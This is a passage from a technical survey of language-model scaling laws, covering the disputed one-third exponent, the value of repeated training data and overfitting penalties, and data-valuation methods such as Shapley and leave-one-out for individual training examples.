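Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that β is close to 1/3 for current language models, and that changing the text hardly affects it. Their argument is based on softmax, which turns a network's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. With two candidates, a lead of 1 in the score gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 73%, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. To give one token a probability near 100%, a network has to make its scores large.

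*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for a single softmax layer. Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly in every context, and training only has to multiply all the scores by a growing factor b. Suppose also that the right token is almost certain even when its lead is small.

- The network remains unsure only where the lead is less than about 1/b. If small leads are not especially rare, the share of such contexts, and with it the reducible loss, is proportional to 1/b.
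- The slope of the loss with respect to b is then proportional to 1/b². Gradient descent moves in proportion to the slope, so b grows more and more slowly.
- A quantity that grows at a rate of 1/b² takes a time proportional to b³ to reach b. After t steps at a constant learning rate, b is proportional to t^(1/3) and the loss to 1/t^(1/3).

Doubling b therefore halves the loss but takes eight times as many steps. The argument requires predictions that are already sharp but still far less sharp than the true distribution. It does not require a power law in the data. In experiments with a one-layer network, the loss followed the one-third law when the target probabilities were concentrated on a few outcomes, and fell almost exponentially when they were spread evenly.

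In a single pass through the data, the number of training steps t is proportional to the number of tokens D, so a law relating loss to t also relates loss to D. Liu and Gore conclude that pre-training may be limited by the number of steps rather than the supply of unique data. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, further steps should lower the loss even if they reuse old text.

Language models provide fairly good evidence that the exponent is near 1/3, and weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on the data. Liu and Gore fitted loss against training time for four Pythia models, a public family of language models, and got exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. The 2022 and 2024 fits to the Chinchilla runs gave 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of 1/3. But all the Pythia models were trained on the same collection of text, so their agreement can't show whether different text would change the exponent.

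The explanation has since been revised to include attention, where language models also use softmax to set how much weight each earlier token gets. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, found that late in training the scores in some attention layers kept growing at roughly the predicted rate, while those in the output layer did not. They then trained a small model to match another model's raw scores, which bypasses the output softmax, and the one-third law still appeared late in the run. This is evidence against the output layer as the sole cause and for the general mechanism, which applies to any softmax that has to become sharp. The theory still leaves out the noise from training on small batches and most effects of the optimiser, both of which affect how training steps translate into tokens.

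### Power laws without power-law data

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained models on data without power laws. They drew a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated sequences by following randomly chosen links from point to point, and trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next point. No point or link was much more common than the others, and correlations within the sequences decayed exponentially. The loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. A power law fitted the curves far better than an exponential.

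Power-law data is therefore not necessary for a power-law learning curve. It may still be the cause in language, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 means they learned more slowly than a program that counted how often each point follows each other point, which would have an exponent of 1. The exponent is also far from 1/3, but this does not refute the one-third hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns cases where one answer is nearly certain and here each point has about 13 equally likely successors.

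The same paper's results on text are harder to reconcile with a universal 1/3. Two-layer transformers trained on web text gave an average exponent of 0.51. It was 0.55 on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of neighbouring token pairs, and about 0.46 on text generated by one- and two-layer language models. The exponent changed little as the text became simpler, as Liu and Gore would expect, but it stayed near one half. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size, most exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6, a range that includes 1/3 but doesn't favour it over other values.

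### What the two sides make of each other's evidence

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored the irreducible loss E in their analysis. A fit without E understates β, as with the exponent of 0.066 from Hestness and colleagues. On a logarithmic plot, the apparent exponent equals β times the reducible share of the loss, so a curve with a true β of 1/3 would have a slope of 0.185 where 56% of the loss is reducible and 0.141 where 42% is. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out E can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

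Despite this objection, the agreement between the prediction and the measurement still supports the idea that data extends the usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the whole loss as well, so the prediction and the measurement both leave out E. But the objection does mean that 0.185 and 0.141 are not directly comparable with the β in the Chinchilla law, so they do not by themselves contradict 1/3.

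Cagnetta and colleagues do not discuss the one-third hypothesis, but their measurements are some evidence against it. The intervals for the TinyStories and WikiText exponents do not overlap, although the models and methods were much the same. If the exponent were universal, the gap would have to come from a difference in E.

Liu and Gore propose that both theories hold at different stages of training. Early on, predictions are vague, softmax has little effect, and the data sets the exponent at 0.14 to 0.19. Later, predictions become sharp and the one-third law applies. This would fit the steeper slopes in long runs. But if limited data and limited steps each add a term to the loss, the term that falls more slowly should eventually dominate, making the curve shallower, not steeper. The two experiments also measured different things. Cagnetta's team let each model make many passes over the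 data, usually between 8 and 20, and kept the best result, so steps were plentiful and unique data was scarce. Most of the evidence for 1/3 comes from runs in which data and steps increased together.

The theories have different implications for the value of better data. If rare patterns set the rate, an example is valuable when it contains something the model has not seen. In the calculation above, after 10,100 examples, one more example drawn only from unseen patterns is worth over a hundred drawn at random. If correlations set the rate, different text can change the exponent, and the advantage of a larger exponent grows with the size of the dataset. A larger exponent doesn't always mean better data, though. TinyStories has a larger exponent than Wikipedia because its text is easier to predict from a short context, but a model trained on it learns only to write simple stories.

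Under the one-third hypothesis, better data lowers the coefficient B but does not change the exponent. Cutting B by 10% still lowers the loss as much as 37% more tokens would, at any dataset size. Liu and Gore expect similar gains from better choices of learning rate, batch size and optimiser.

An experiment could separate the theories by varying unique tokens and training steps independently, on at least two kinds of text with different values of γ/(2κ). Artificial grammars would suit this because researchers can adjust γ and κ separately and choose grammars simple enough that they can calculate E exactly. The table shows how much of the reducible loss should remain, using the TinyStories and WikiText exponents as examples.

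| Change | If correlations set the exponent | If softmax sets the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times the unique tokens, with ample steps | 68% or 75%, depending on the text | Nearly all, if the data was already varied |
| 8 times the steps, with the same tokens | Nearly all, if steps were already ample | 50% for either text |

None of these papers reports such an experiment. Its second row would need a limit on passes over the same tokens, because too many lead to overfitting, which neither theory covers.

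## What repeated data is worth

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. This is increasingly necessary because computing power grows faster than the supply of text. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), pre-training compute quadruples every year, while web text grows by 3%. If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, four times the compute requires twice the tokens. After five years, a developer who had already used all the available text would need 32 times as many tokens. Only 16% more text would exist, so the developer would have to train on all of it about 28 times. Text is already scarce in most languages other than English and in many specialised subjects.

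The Chinchilla law covers only a single pass over the data. To extend it to repeated data, researchers separate the number of unique tokens, U, from the total number of training tokens, D. If R is the number of repeats after the first pass, then D = U(1 + R), so four epochs means R = 3. The value of the repeats is the amount of fresh text that would have lowered the loss equally.

### The effective-data formula

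Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, because the model has already learned part of what the text contains. Adding up the shrinking values gives a geometric series, which they approximated with a smooth formula:

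effective data = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

This number replaces D in the data term of the Chinchilla law. The constant R\* sets how fast repeats lose value. A fit to 182 training runs put it at 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. For a dataset of 10 billion unique tokens, the formula gives the following values.

| Epochs | Training tokens | Worth in fresh tokens | Worth of the last epoch, relative to fresh text |
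|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 40 billion | 37.3 billion | 85% |
| 16 | 160 billion | 105.8 billion | 39% |
| 64 | 640 billion | 161.3 billion | 2% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 163.9 billion | 0% |

Training for 64 epochs instead of 16 takes four times as much compute but yields only about 50% more effective data. Repetition cannot raise the effective data above 16.4 times the size of the dataset.

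The claim that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text has direct support. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size for one epoch on 178 billion. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They also tested a smaller model on 19 language tasks and found no significant difference in scores between fresh text and text repeated for up to four epochs.

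The values for 16 and 64 epochs depend much more on the fitted constant. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the same formula to their own runs and got an R\* of 7.8. They got 23.8 when they fitted it to the 2023 runs and also refitted the Chinchilla constants. Sixteen epochs of 10 billion tokens would be worth 76 billion fresh tokens with an R\* of 7.8 and 121 billion with an R\* of 23.8.

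### When repetition raises the loss

Under this formula, effective data always grows with R, so the predicted loss falls until it levels off and never rises. In practice, the test loss often rises again because the model overfits. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs, including some of 44 epochs, and left such runs out of the fit where they could identify them. They expected suitable regularisation (any change to training that discourages memorising) to prevent the rise.

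Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how often repetition does harm. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with a model of the same size trained once on the same tokens. In about a quarter of the cases where they had both runs, the repeated run ended with the higher loss. No value of R\* can reproduce this result, since effective data never falls below U.

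They also measured the worth of repeated tokens directly from the losses of one-epoch runs. The second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text, which agrees with the 2023 formula. Over eight epochs, the formula gives repeated tokens an average worth of 80% of fresh ones, regardless of model size. The measured average was about 65% when the model trained on 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and zero or less when it trained on five tokens per parameter. These models were trained without weight decay, a common form of regularisation, so repeated tokens would probably be worth more to better-regularised models.

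Lovelace and colleagues keep the idea that repeats help but add a separate cost for overfitting. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The repeated runs covered a narrower range, with at most 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. They first fitted the Chinchilla law to the one-epoch runs, then used it to predict the repeated runs as if every token were fresh. The measured losses were higher than predicted, and the gap grew with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrank with the amount of unique data. The simplest formula with these properties is

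L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·(N/U)

The constant P, fitted at 0.023, sets the strength of overfitting. A model with 250 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens has a ratio of parameters to unique tokens (N/U) of 2.5, so each repeat adds 0.023 × 2.5, or about 0.058, to the loss.

| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.891 | 0 | 1.891 |
| 2 | 1.406 | 0.058 | 1.464 |
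| 4 | 1.046 | 0.173 | 1.218 |
| 8 | 0.777 | 0.403 | 1.181 |
| 16 | 0.578 | 0.864 | 1.443 |

The best number of epochs is about six. Doubling the model size doubles the penalty and lowers the best number to about four, while doubling the unique data instead raises it. For the same text, the best number of epochs is therefore higher for a small model than for a large one.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with three more constants reaches 99%. In that version the penalty grows as R^1.7, so doubling the number of repeats roughly triples the penalty.

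Lovelace and colleagues also tested the formula on new training runs, using the version with all four penalty constants. They fixed the number of unique tokens and arithmetic operations, calculated the model size and number of epochs that would minimise the loss under each law, and trained those models. The results are perplexities, which are e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 18 equally likely tokens.

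| Law used to plan the run (500 million unique tokens) | 10^19 operations | 2×10^19 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats count as fresh | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs: 20.44 |
| Effective data | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs: 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs: 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

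The choice of law hardly mattered at the smaller budget, but at the larger one, planning with either of the older laws produced a worse model than it had with half the budget. The difference between 20.44 and 17.73 is 0.14 in loss. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because the two perplexities the paper reports for the configuration with 700 million parameters and five epochs differ by only 0.04. The best model was also twice as large as any used to fit the formula, so the formula worked somewhat outside the range of sizes it was fitted on.

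### Larger models or more epochs

This advice contradicts that of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended smaller models trained for more epochs. Their law also discounts parameters beyond the number that is optimal under the Chinchilla law for U unique tokens. These extra parameters lose value exponentially, with a constant of 5.3 in place of R\*. Because 5.3 is smaller than R\* (15.4), extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra epochs, so under their law most new compute should go into epochs.

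Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants that the 2023 fit started from. Muennighoff and colleagues took these constants of the Chinchilla law from older runs by Hoffmann's team, which used the same web text but different software and text preparation. Those constants account for only 71% of the variation among the 2023 team's own one-epoch runs, which repeat no data, while constants fitted to those runs account for 99%. Using the refitted values raises the constant for excess parameters from 5.3 to about 3,300. The discount, which had mostly made up for the poor baseline, then practically disappears. The 2023 law then also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

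That explains the advice, but it does not explain one of the experiments behind it. In 2023 the team spent 9.3×10^21 operations on each of two models that shared 25 billion unique tokens. One had the size given by the Chinchilla law. The other had 27% fewer parameters and about 37% more training tokens, and it reached a lower loss. A refit cannot change that result. This is only one comparison, but it used over 400 times the compute of the largest test in the table above, so the case for larger models is stronger for small datasets than for large ones.

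A third answer, from Chai and Xiong's fit, is that extra compute is best used to increase model size and epochs together, each roughly as the square root of compute, until the loss stops improving. With 500 million unique tokens, the loss stops improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range of model sizes they trained, using more compute than that makes the model worse.

They also explain why studies disagree about whether large models tolerate repetition. Repeating text instead of using fresh text raised the loss by an amount nearly proportional to R·N/U, the same combination as in the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. When every model had 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, it stayed close to 4 from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion. A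 number of epochs that works in a small trial therefore carries over to a larger model only if the larger model also gets more unique text.

The order of the repeats matters too. Training on each part of the dataset several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset before repeating it, raises the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text. Shuffling the parts within each epoch changes the loss by less than 0.01.

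### How training choices change the value of the same data

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise individual passages. Language models are commonly trained with a weight decay of 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments at 1.0, and the overfitting constant P fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. For the model in the worked example, with 250 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the best number of epochs rises from about 6 to about 13 with the new constants, and the best loss falls from 3.66 to 3.41. With a weight decay of 0.1, the same model would need about 150 million unique tokens to reach that loss.

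Strong weight decay also makes it harder for a model to learn patterns that hold in new text, and in a single pass it gave a higher loss at every compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens, it was predicted to overtake the usual setting at about 3×10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, it gave a perplexity of 20.34, compared with 23.13 for the usual setting. The effective-data formula also fit the strongly regularised runs much better, accounting for 95% of the variation among those that repeated data. These results support the 2023 team's expectation that regularisation could prevent most of the rise in loss.

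Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, the best loss they found was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each model size. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, over 30 times the usual setting. With this tuning, larger models always had lower loss, and extrapolating the trend gave an estimated loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

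Averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a group of independently trained models, lowered the loss further. Each model overfits differently, so averaging cancels some of the errors. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size gave a loss of 3.17. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much unique data to match that loss, and 2.29 times as much to match 3.43.

Both of these multiples are extrapolations, but the models that Kim and colleagues actually trained came fairly close to them. The best single model was worth 2.09 times the data, and an ensemble of five was worth 3.75 times. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the team also trained one small model on a mix of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size.

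In fits to datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, the data exponent was between 0.23 and 0.24 for all three recipes. If that holds for larger datasets, a better recipe would multiply the value of the data by the same factor at every size, but returns to new text would still diminish as quickly as before.

Fixed settings also limit the law of Lovelace and colleagues. In their tests with the usual weight decay and 250 million unique tokens, doubling the compute from 5×10^18 to 10^19 operations raised perplexity from 22.91 to 23.13, even though they followed the law both times. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with 100 million tokens. The lowest loss under that recipe was 3.35, at 10^19 operations, and the loss rose with more compute. They fitted formulas for adjusting weight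 decay and learning rate to model size, data and epochs. For example, doubling the epochs calls for about 1.6 times the weight decay. Using these formulas together with ensembles lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much. The point at which more compute stops helping therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the data.

Another way to get more from repeated text is to hide parts of it. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens anywhere in a passage, whereas ordinary autoregressive models learn to predict the next token. The masks change from epoch to epoch, so each pass over the text gives the model a somewhat different task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applied the effective-data formula to both kinds of model and found that diffusion models do better when data is scarce.

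Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, attribute most of that advantage to weak regularisation of the autoregressive models. They reproduced the advantage with 100 million unique tokens, 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. The second pair doesn't prove that autoregressive models are better, because a diffusion model's loss is only an upper bound on the quantity that the autoregressive loss measures exactly, and because they tuned the weight decay for the autoregressive model and reused it for diffusion.

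Masking still helped a little when Xu and colleagues added it to well-regularised autoregressive models. Their method trains on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked, and predicts the next token both times. This lowered the loss in all five paired runs at each model size. The reduction was 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. At 200 to 400 million unique tokens, they estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data, though each training step takes more computation.

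### Repeating one scarce source

Developers often repeat only part of their data. A model for German might train on a small German collection many times while reading new English text throughout. The number of passes through the small collection is its share of the training tokens, times the total number of tokens, divided by the collection's size. If the collection has 50 million tokens and German makes up 2% of a run of 10 billion tokens, the model reads the collection 4 times. At 10%, it reads the collection 20 times.

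Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful data, with scarce sources that included German, French, Swahili and mathematical web pages. Performance on the scarce source peaked after as many as 15 to 20 passes, compared with the usual rule of four. Fresh text from the plentiful source acts as regularisation, because the model keeps learning things it could not learn by memorising the scarce text. In their scaling law, the effective-data formula applies only to the scarce source, and every token from the plentiful source counts in full. Larger models overfitted the scarce text sooner but reached a lower loss on it first.

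The 15 to 20 passes are best for the scarce source but may not be best for everything else the model does. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Danny Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly damaged the model. When Chai and Xiong filled part of a fixed training budget with repeated text, the result was always worse than with fresh text of the same kind, so repeating a source makes sense only when no more of it is available.

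How many times a scarce source can usefully be repeated also depends on how much fresh text accompanies it and how large the model is. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) drew 80% of the training tokens from a scarce source of 100 million tokens. When that source was mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, the loss was about 0.5 lower with 8 passes than with 16, although the run with 16 passes used twice as many tokens, including twice as much fresh text. A developer who applied the small model's setting to the larger one would therefore have trained a much worse model.

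In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, larger models tolerated slightly more repetition. There the scarce source and the whole training run both grew in proportion to the model, so the two results are compatible, for the reason Chai and Xiong give. The kind of text mattered more than model size. Mathematics did best with about five passes, while code, Wikipedia and medical text did best with fewer.

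Nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict which texts are worth repeating. Li and colleagues found that the sources with the lowest loss, meaning the most predictable text, were worth repeating the most times. Chai and Xiong repeated whole datasets and found nearly the opposite. Training for 16 epochs did the most harm with code, which had the least varied tokens of their seven sources, and no harm with books. The two studies measured predictability differently, and only Li and colleagues mixed in fresh text. A developer with a new source still has to test several numbers of passes on a small model, with the same ratio of unique tokens to parameters as in the planned run.

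## What a single example contributes

A scaling law treats all tokens as interchangeable, so it gives the value of an average token but not of a particular one. To find out what one example contributes, researchers compare a model trained with it to one trained without it. The difference depends on the other examples in the training set.

### Marginal contribution, leave-one-out and Shapley value

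Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on a set of examples S. It can be the model's accuracy, or the amount by which training lowered its test loss. The marginal contribution of an example z to S is the gain from adding it:

marginal contribution = V(S with z) − V(S)

The leave-one-out effect is an example's marginal contribution when it is added to the rest of the dataset. The Shapley value is the example's average marginal contribution when it is added to the examples before it, taken over every possible order of the dataset. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied it to training data under the name Data Shapley.

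The two measures can give very different values for duplicates. Suppose a and b are copies of the same example. Either one raises performance by 0.6, and having both is no better than having one. A third example, c, adds 0.3 whatever else is present, so all three together raise it by 0.9.

- **Leave-one-out:** Removing a changes nothing, because b is still there, and removing b changes nothing either. Removing c costs 0.3. The effects are 0, 0 and 0.3.
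- **Shapley:** In three of the six possible orders, a comes before b and adds 0.6. In the other three it adds nothing. The average is 0.3, and the same holds for b. Example c adds 0.3 in every order. The values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3.

The leave-one-out effect correctly predicts what happens when a developer deletes one example. But if a training set contains two copies of an example, and having at least one of them raises performance by 0.6, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. A developer who deleted every example with an effect of zero would delete both copies and lose the 0.6. The Shapley value divides the 0.6 between the copies, giving each 0.3, although deleting only one would leave performance unchanged.

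### The case for the Shapley value

Ghorbani and Zou argue that a fair valuation should satisfy three conditions:

- An example that makes no difference to any set it joins has a value of zero.
- Two examples that always make the same difference have the same value.
- If performance is a sum of scores, such as scores on separate test items, an example's value is the sum of its values for each score.

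They present these three conditions as enough to determine the Shapley formula up to a constant factor, but the leave-one-out effect also satisfies all three. It fails a fourth condition, efficiency, which Deng and colleagues include in their list. Efficiency requires the values of all the examples to add up to the performance of the whole dataset. In the example with duplicates, the Shapley values add up to 0.9 and the leave-one-out effects to 0.3.

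Efficiency is essential for dividing a fixed payment, but it's less clear why it matters for other uses. According to Deng and colleagues, Yongchan Kwon and James Zou argue that test performance is seldom tied directly to money, and that most other uses need only a ranking of the examples. If efficiency isn't required, many other averages of the marginal contribution become acceptable.

We can compare these averages by including each other example in the training set with probability q. Example a then contributes 0.6 whenever b is absent, or 0.6(1 − q) on average. The leave-one-out effect uses q = 1, which gives 0. The Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, uses q = 1/2, which gives 0.3. The Shapley value averages over all q between 0 and 1, which also gives 0.3. With a third copy in the dataset, the average contribution becomes 0.6(1 − q)². Each copy then has a Banzhaf value of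 0.15 and a Shapley value of 0.2, and only the Shapley values of the three copies add up to 0.6.

Researchers prefer other weightings mainly because measured performance is noisy. Kwon and Zou put more weight on small training sets, where a single example changes performance enough to detect. Among averages of this kind, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in measured performance before its ranking of examples changes.

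Even for payments, the Shapley value can reward people for submitting duplicates. If the owner of a submits a second copy, each of the three copies is worth 0.2. The owner of a then receives 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the owner of b receives 0.2, although the data contains nothing new. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly their Shapley value. They point out that it leaves out privacy and other personal considerations and depends on the learning method, the performance measure and the rest of the data.

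### Choosing data by Shapley value

Shapley values are good at exposing bad data. Ghorbani and Zou gave wrong labels to 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing, then looked for the errors by checking the examples with the lowest values first. Ranking by Shapley value found the errors with fewer checks than ranking by leave-one-out effect, which did reasonably well on the flowers but no better than random checking on the emails and clothing. They also trained a skin-lesion classifier on 1,155 images from a web search. Dropping the images with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised its accuracy on expert images from 29.6% to 37.8%.

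Choosing the best subset of good data is harder. A buyer who can afford two of the three examples above should take c and one of the copies, for a performance of 0.9. The two copies together give only 0.6, but all three examples have the same Shapley value, so the values give no reason to avoid that pair. The values would also be equal if the three examples were unrelated and each added 0.3, but then every pair would be equally good.

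Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give a similar example and prove a general result in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. A dataset of n examples has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, each with its own performance, but only n Shapley values, so very different datasets can have identical values. Without further assumptions, a rule that uses only these values to pick the better of two subsets does no better than guessing in the worst case. The result also applies to the leave-one-out effect and the Banzhaf value.

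Real datasets are rarely the worst case. Wang's team prove that the Shapley value selects the best subset when a dataset mixes clean and bad examples, the subset has room for exactly the clean ones, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never hurts. This is consistent with its success with wrong labels. They prove the same result for any dataset in which each example has a fixed score and performance rises with the sum of the scores. This condition allows diminishing returns but rules out duplicates, because a copy's score would have to depend on whether the other copy was present. In their experiments, the Shapley value selected better subsets when the dataset came closer to meeting the condition, which could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether it beats random choice.

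### Cheaper estimates

Computing an exact Shapley value requires training a model on every subset of the data, which takes over a million training runs for just 20 examples. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the value by adding examples one at a time in random orders, retraining after each addition and averaging each example's gains. They stop partway through an order once performance is close to that of the full dataset, and count the remaining contributions as zero. This saves time because of diminishing returns, though it biases the estimates slightly. A faster version takes one training step per example instead of retraining.

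According to Deng and colleagues, methods that retrain the model need a number of runs at least proportional to the size of the dataset, which rules them out for large language models. One alternative is to replace the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item using the most similar training examples. Once the examples are sorted by distance from the test item, a formula gives their exact Shapley values for this classifier. These values may not be exact for the original model.

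Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing up the credit at each training step. Every example in a batch has a gradient, the list of slopes of its loss with respect to the parameters. The developer also picks a validation example, an item outside the training set on which to measure progress. If a step is small, the fall in the validation loss is close to a sum of separate terms, one for each training example in the batch:

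credit = learning rate × (gradient of the training example · gradient of the validation example)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The credit is positive if both examples push the parameters in the same direction. Because the terms add up, an example's marginal contribution is the same regardless of the order in which examples are added, so its credit is its Shapley value for that step. Its value for the run is the sum of its credits over all steps.

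The one-parameter model from the start shows how accurate this formula is. It had training examples with the values 4, 6 and 11, and its first step moved θ from 0 to 3.5. For a validation example with the value 8, that step reduced the loss from 64 to 20.25, a drop of 43.75. The formula gives the three examples credits of 10.7, 16 and 29.3. Their total, 56, is too high because the slope becomes less steep during the step. Correcting for curvature changes the credits to 8.3, 12.5 and 22.9, which add up to 43.75. Steps in a language model are much smaller. For GPT-2, the simple formula was usually within 10% of the true change in loss, and the corrected one within 4%.

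Unlike the original Shapley value, these values treat the parameters at each step as fixed, although the parameters would have been different if the example had been missing from the start. If a model reaches copy a first and learns it at once, a gets most of the credit and b gets little, so the values depend on the order of examples in that particular run. Wang's team consider this an advantage for explaining one particular model, since retraining gives only an average over the models that the same method might produce. The developer must choose the validation data before training begins, a practical drawback that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out.

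When Wang's team trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a large public collection of text, general text contributed most early in training, whatever the validation text was about, and text on the same subject as the validation text contributed most later. About 16% of the pieces of text had negative values, although the makers of the Pile had already filtered it. An original passage also contributed substantially to predicting a complete rewrite of it, so a model can benefit from a text without copying its wording.

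### How the contribution shrinks as the dataset grows

The Shapley value averages over training sets of every size, from none of the other examples to all of them. It is also tied to one fixed dataset, which *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls a fundamental limitation. The remedy in that paper is to average over datasets drawn at random from the same source. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, also draw the other examples at random, but look at each dataset size separately. They propose that the average marginal contribution of an example z to k random others follows a power law:

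average contribution of z at size k ≈ c(z)/k^ρ(z)

Each example has its own coefficient c(z) and exponent ρ(z) (α in the paper). The coefficient is negative for harmful examples.

Covert and colleagues tested the law with logistic regression, small neural networks and support vector machines on particle-physics measurements (MiniBooNE), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB). For each of 1,000 reviews, for example, they trained logistic regression models with and without that review at ten dataset sizes between 100 and 1,000, using 1,000 random sets of other reviews at each size. For most examples, the average contribution at each dataset size lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

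Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the law accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation in average contributions (R² from 0.929 to 0.993). Each example had two constants of its own, which made a close fit easier to achieve. Predicting contributions at sizes outside the fitted range is a harder test. For the reviews, R² fell once the size passed 2,500, but the predictions still ranked the examples well.

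The exponents were mostly between 1 and 1.5, so a tenfold increase in data reduces a typical example's contribution by a factor of 10 to 32.

The scaling law for a whole dataset implies that one more random example contributes βB/k^(1+β) on average at dataset size k. This marginal return falls with an exponent of 1 + β, which is 1.3 if β is 0.3. Individual examples can have higher or lower exponents, as long as their contributions average out to this curve.

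For the average of n readings, β is 1 and the exponent is 2. Suppose again that σ² is 100, so a typical reading is off by 10. The table shows how much one more reading reduces the expected squared error, averaged over all possible sets of earlier readings.

| Error of the new reading | Added to 10 readings | Added to 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.74 | 0.0197 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0099 |
| 20 | −1.57 | −0.0195 |

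For large k, these values approach (2σ² − ε²)/k², where ε is the error of the new reading. A reading helps if its squared error is less than twice the average, and a perfect reading is worth twice as much as a typical one. Covert and colleagues derive the same rule for linear regression, where an example with unusual inputs has a larger effect, whether it helps or hurts. In this case, every example's value falls with the same exponent, 2, as the dataset grows, so the ranking of examples is the same at every dataset size.

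The measured exponents were lower than 2, perhaps partly because the test set was limited in size. The best parameters for 1,000 particular test items differ slightly from the best parameters for the source as a whole. Each new example moves the model towards or away from the test set's optimum by an amount proportional to 1/k, so its contribution also falls as 1/k. These effects cancel out over many examples, so the average contribution can fall faster than most individual contributions. Covert and colleagues say their theory is too loose to predict exact exponents.

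### The best example depends on the size of the dataset

When exponents differ, the curves of two examples can cross. Suppose that example x contributes 10/k^1.5 and example y contributes 0.5/k.

| Dataset size (k) | x contributes | y contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
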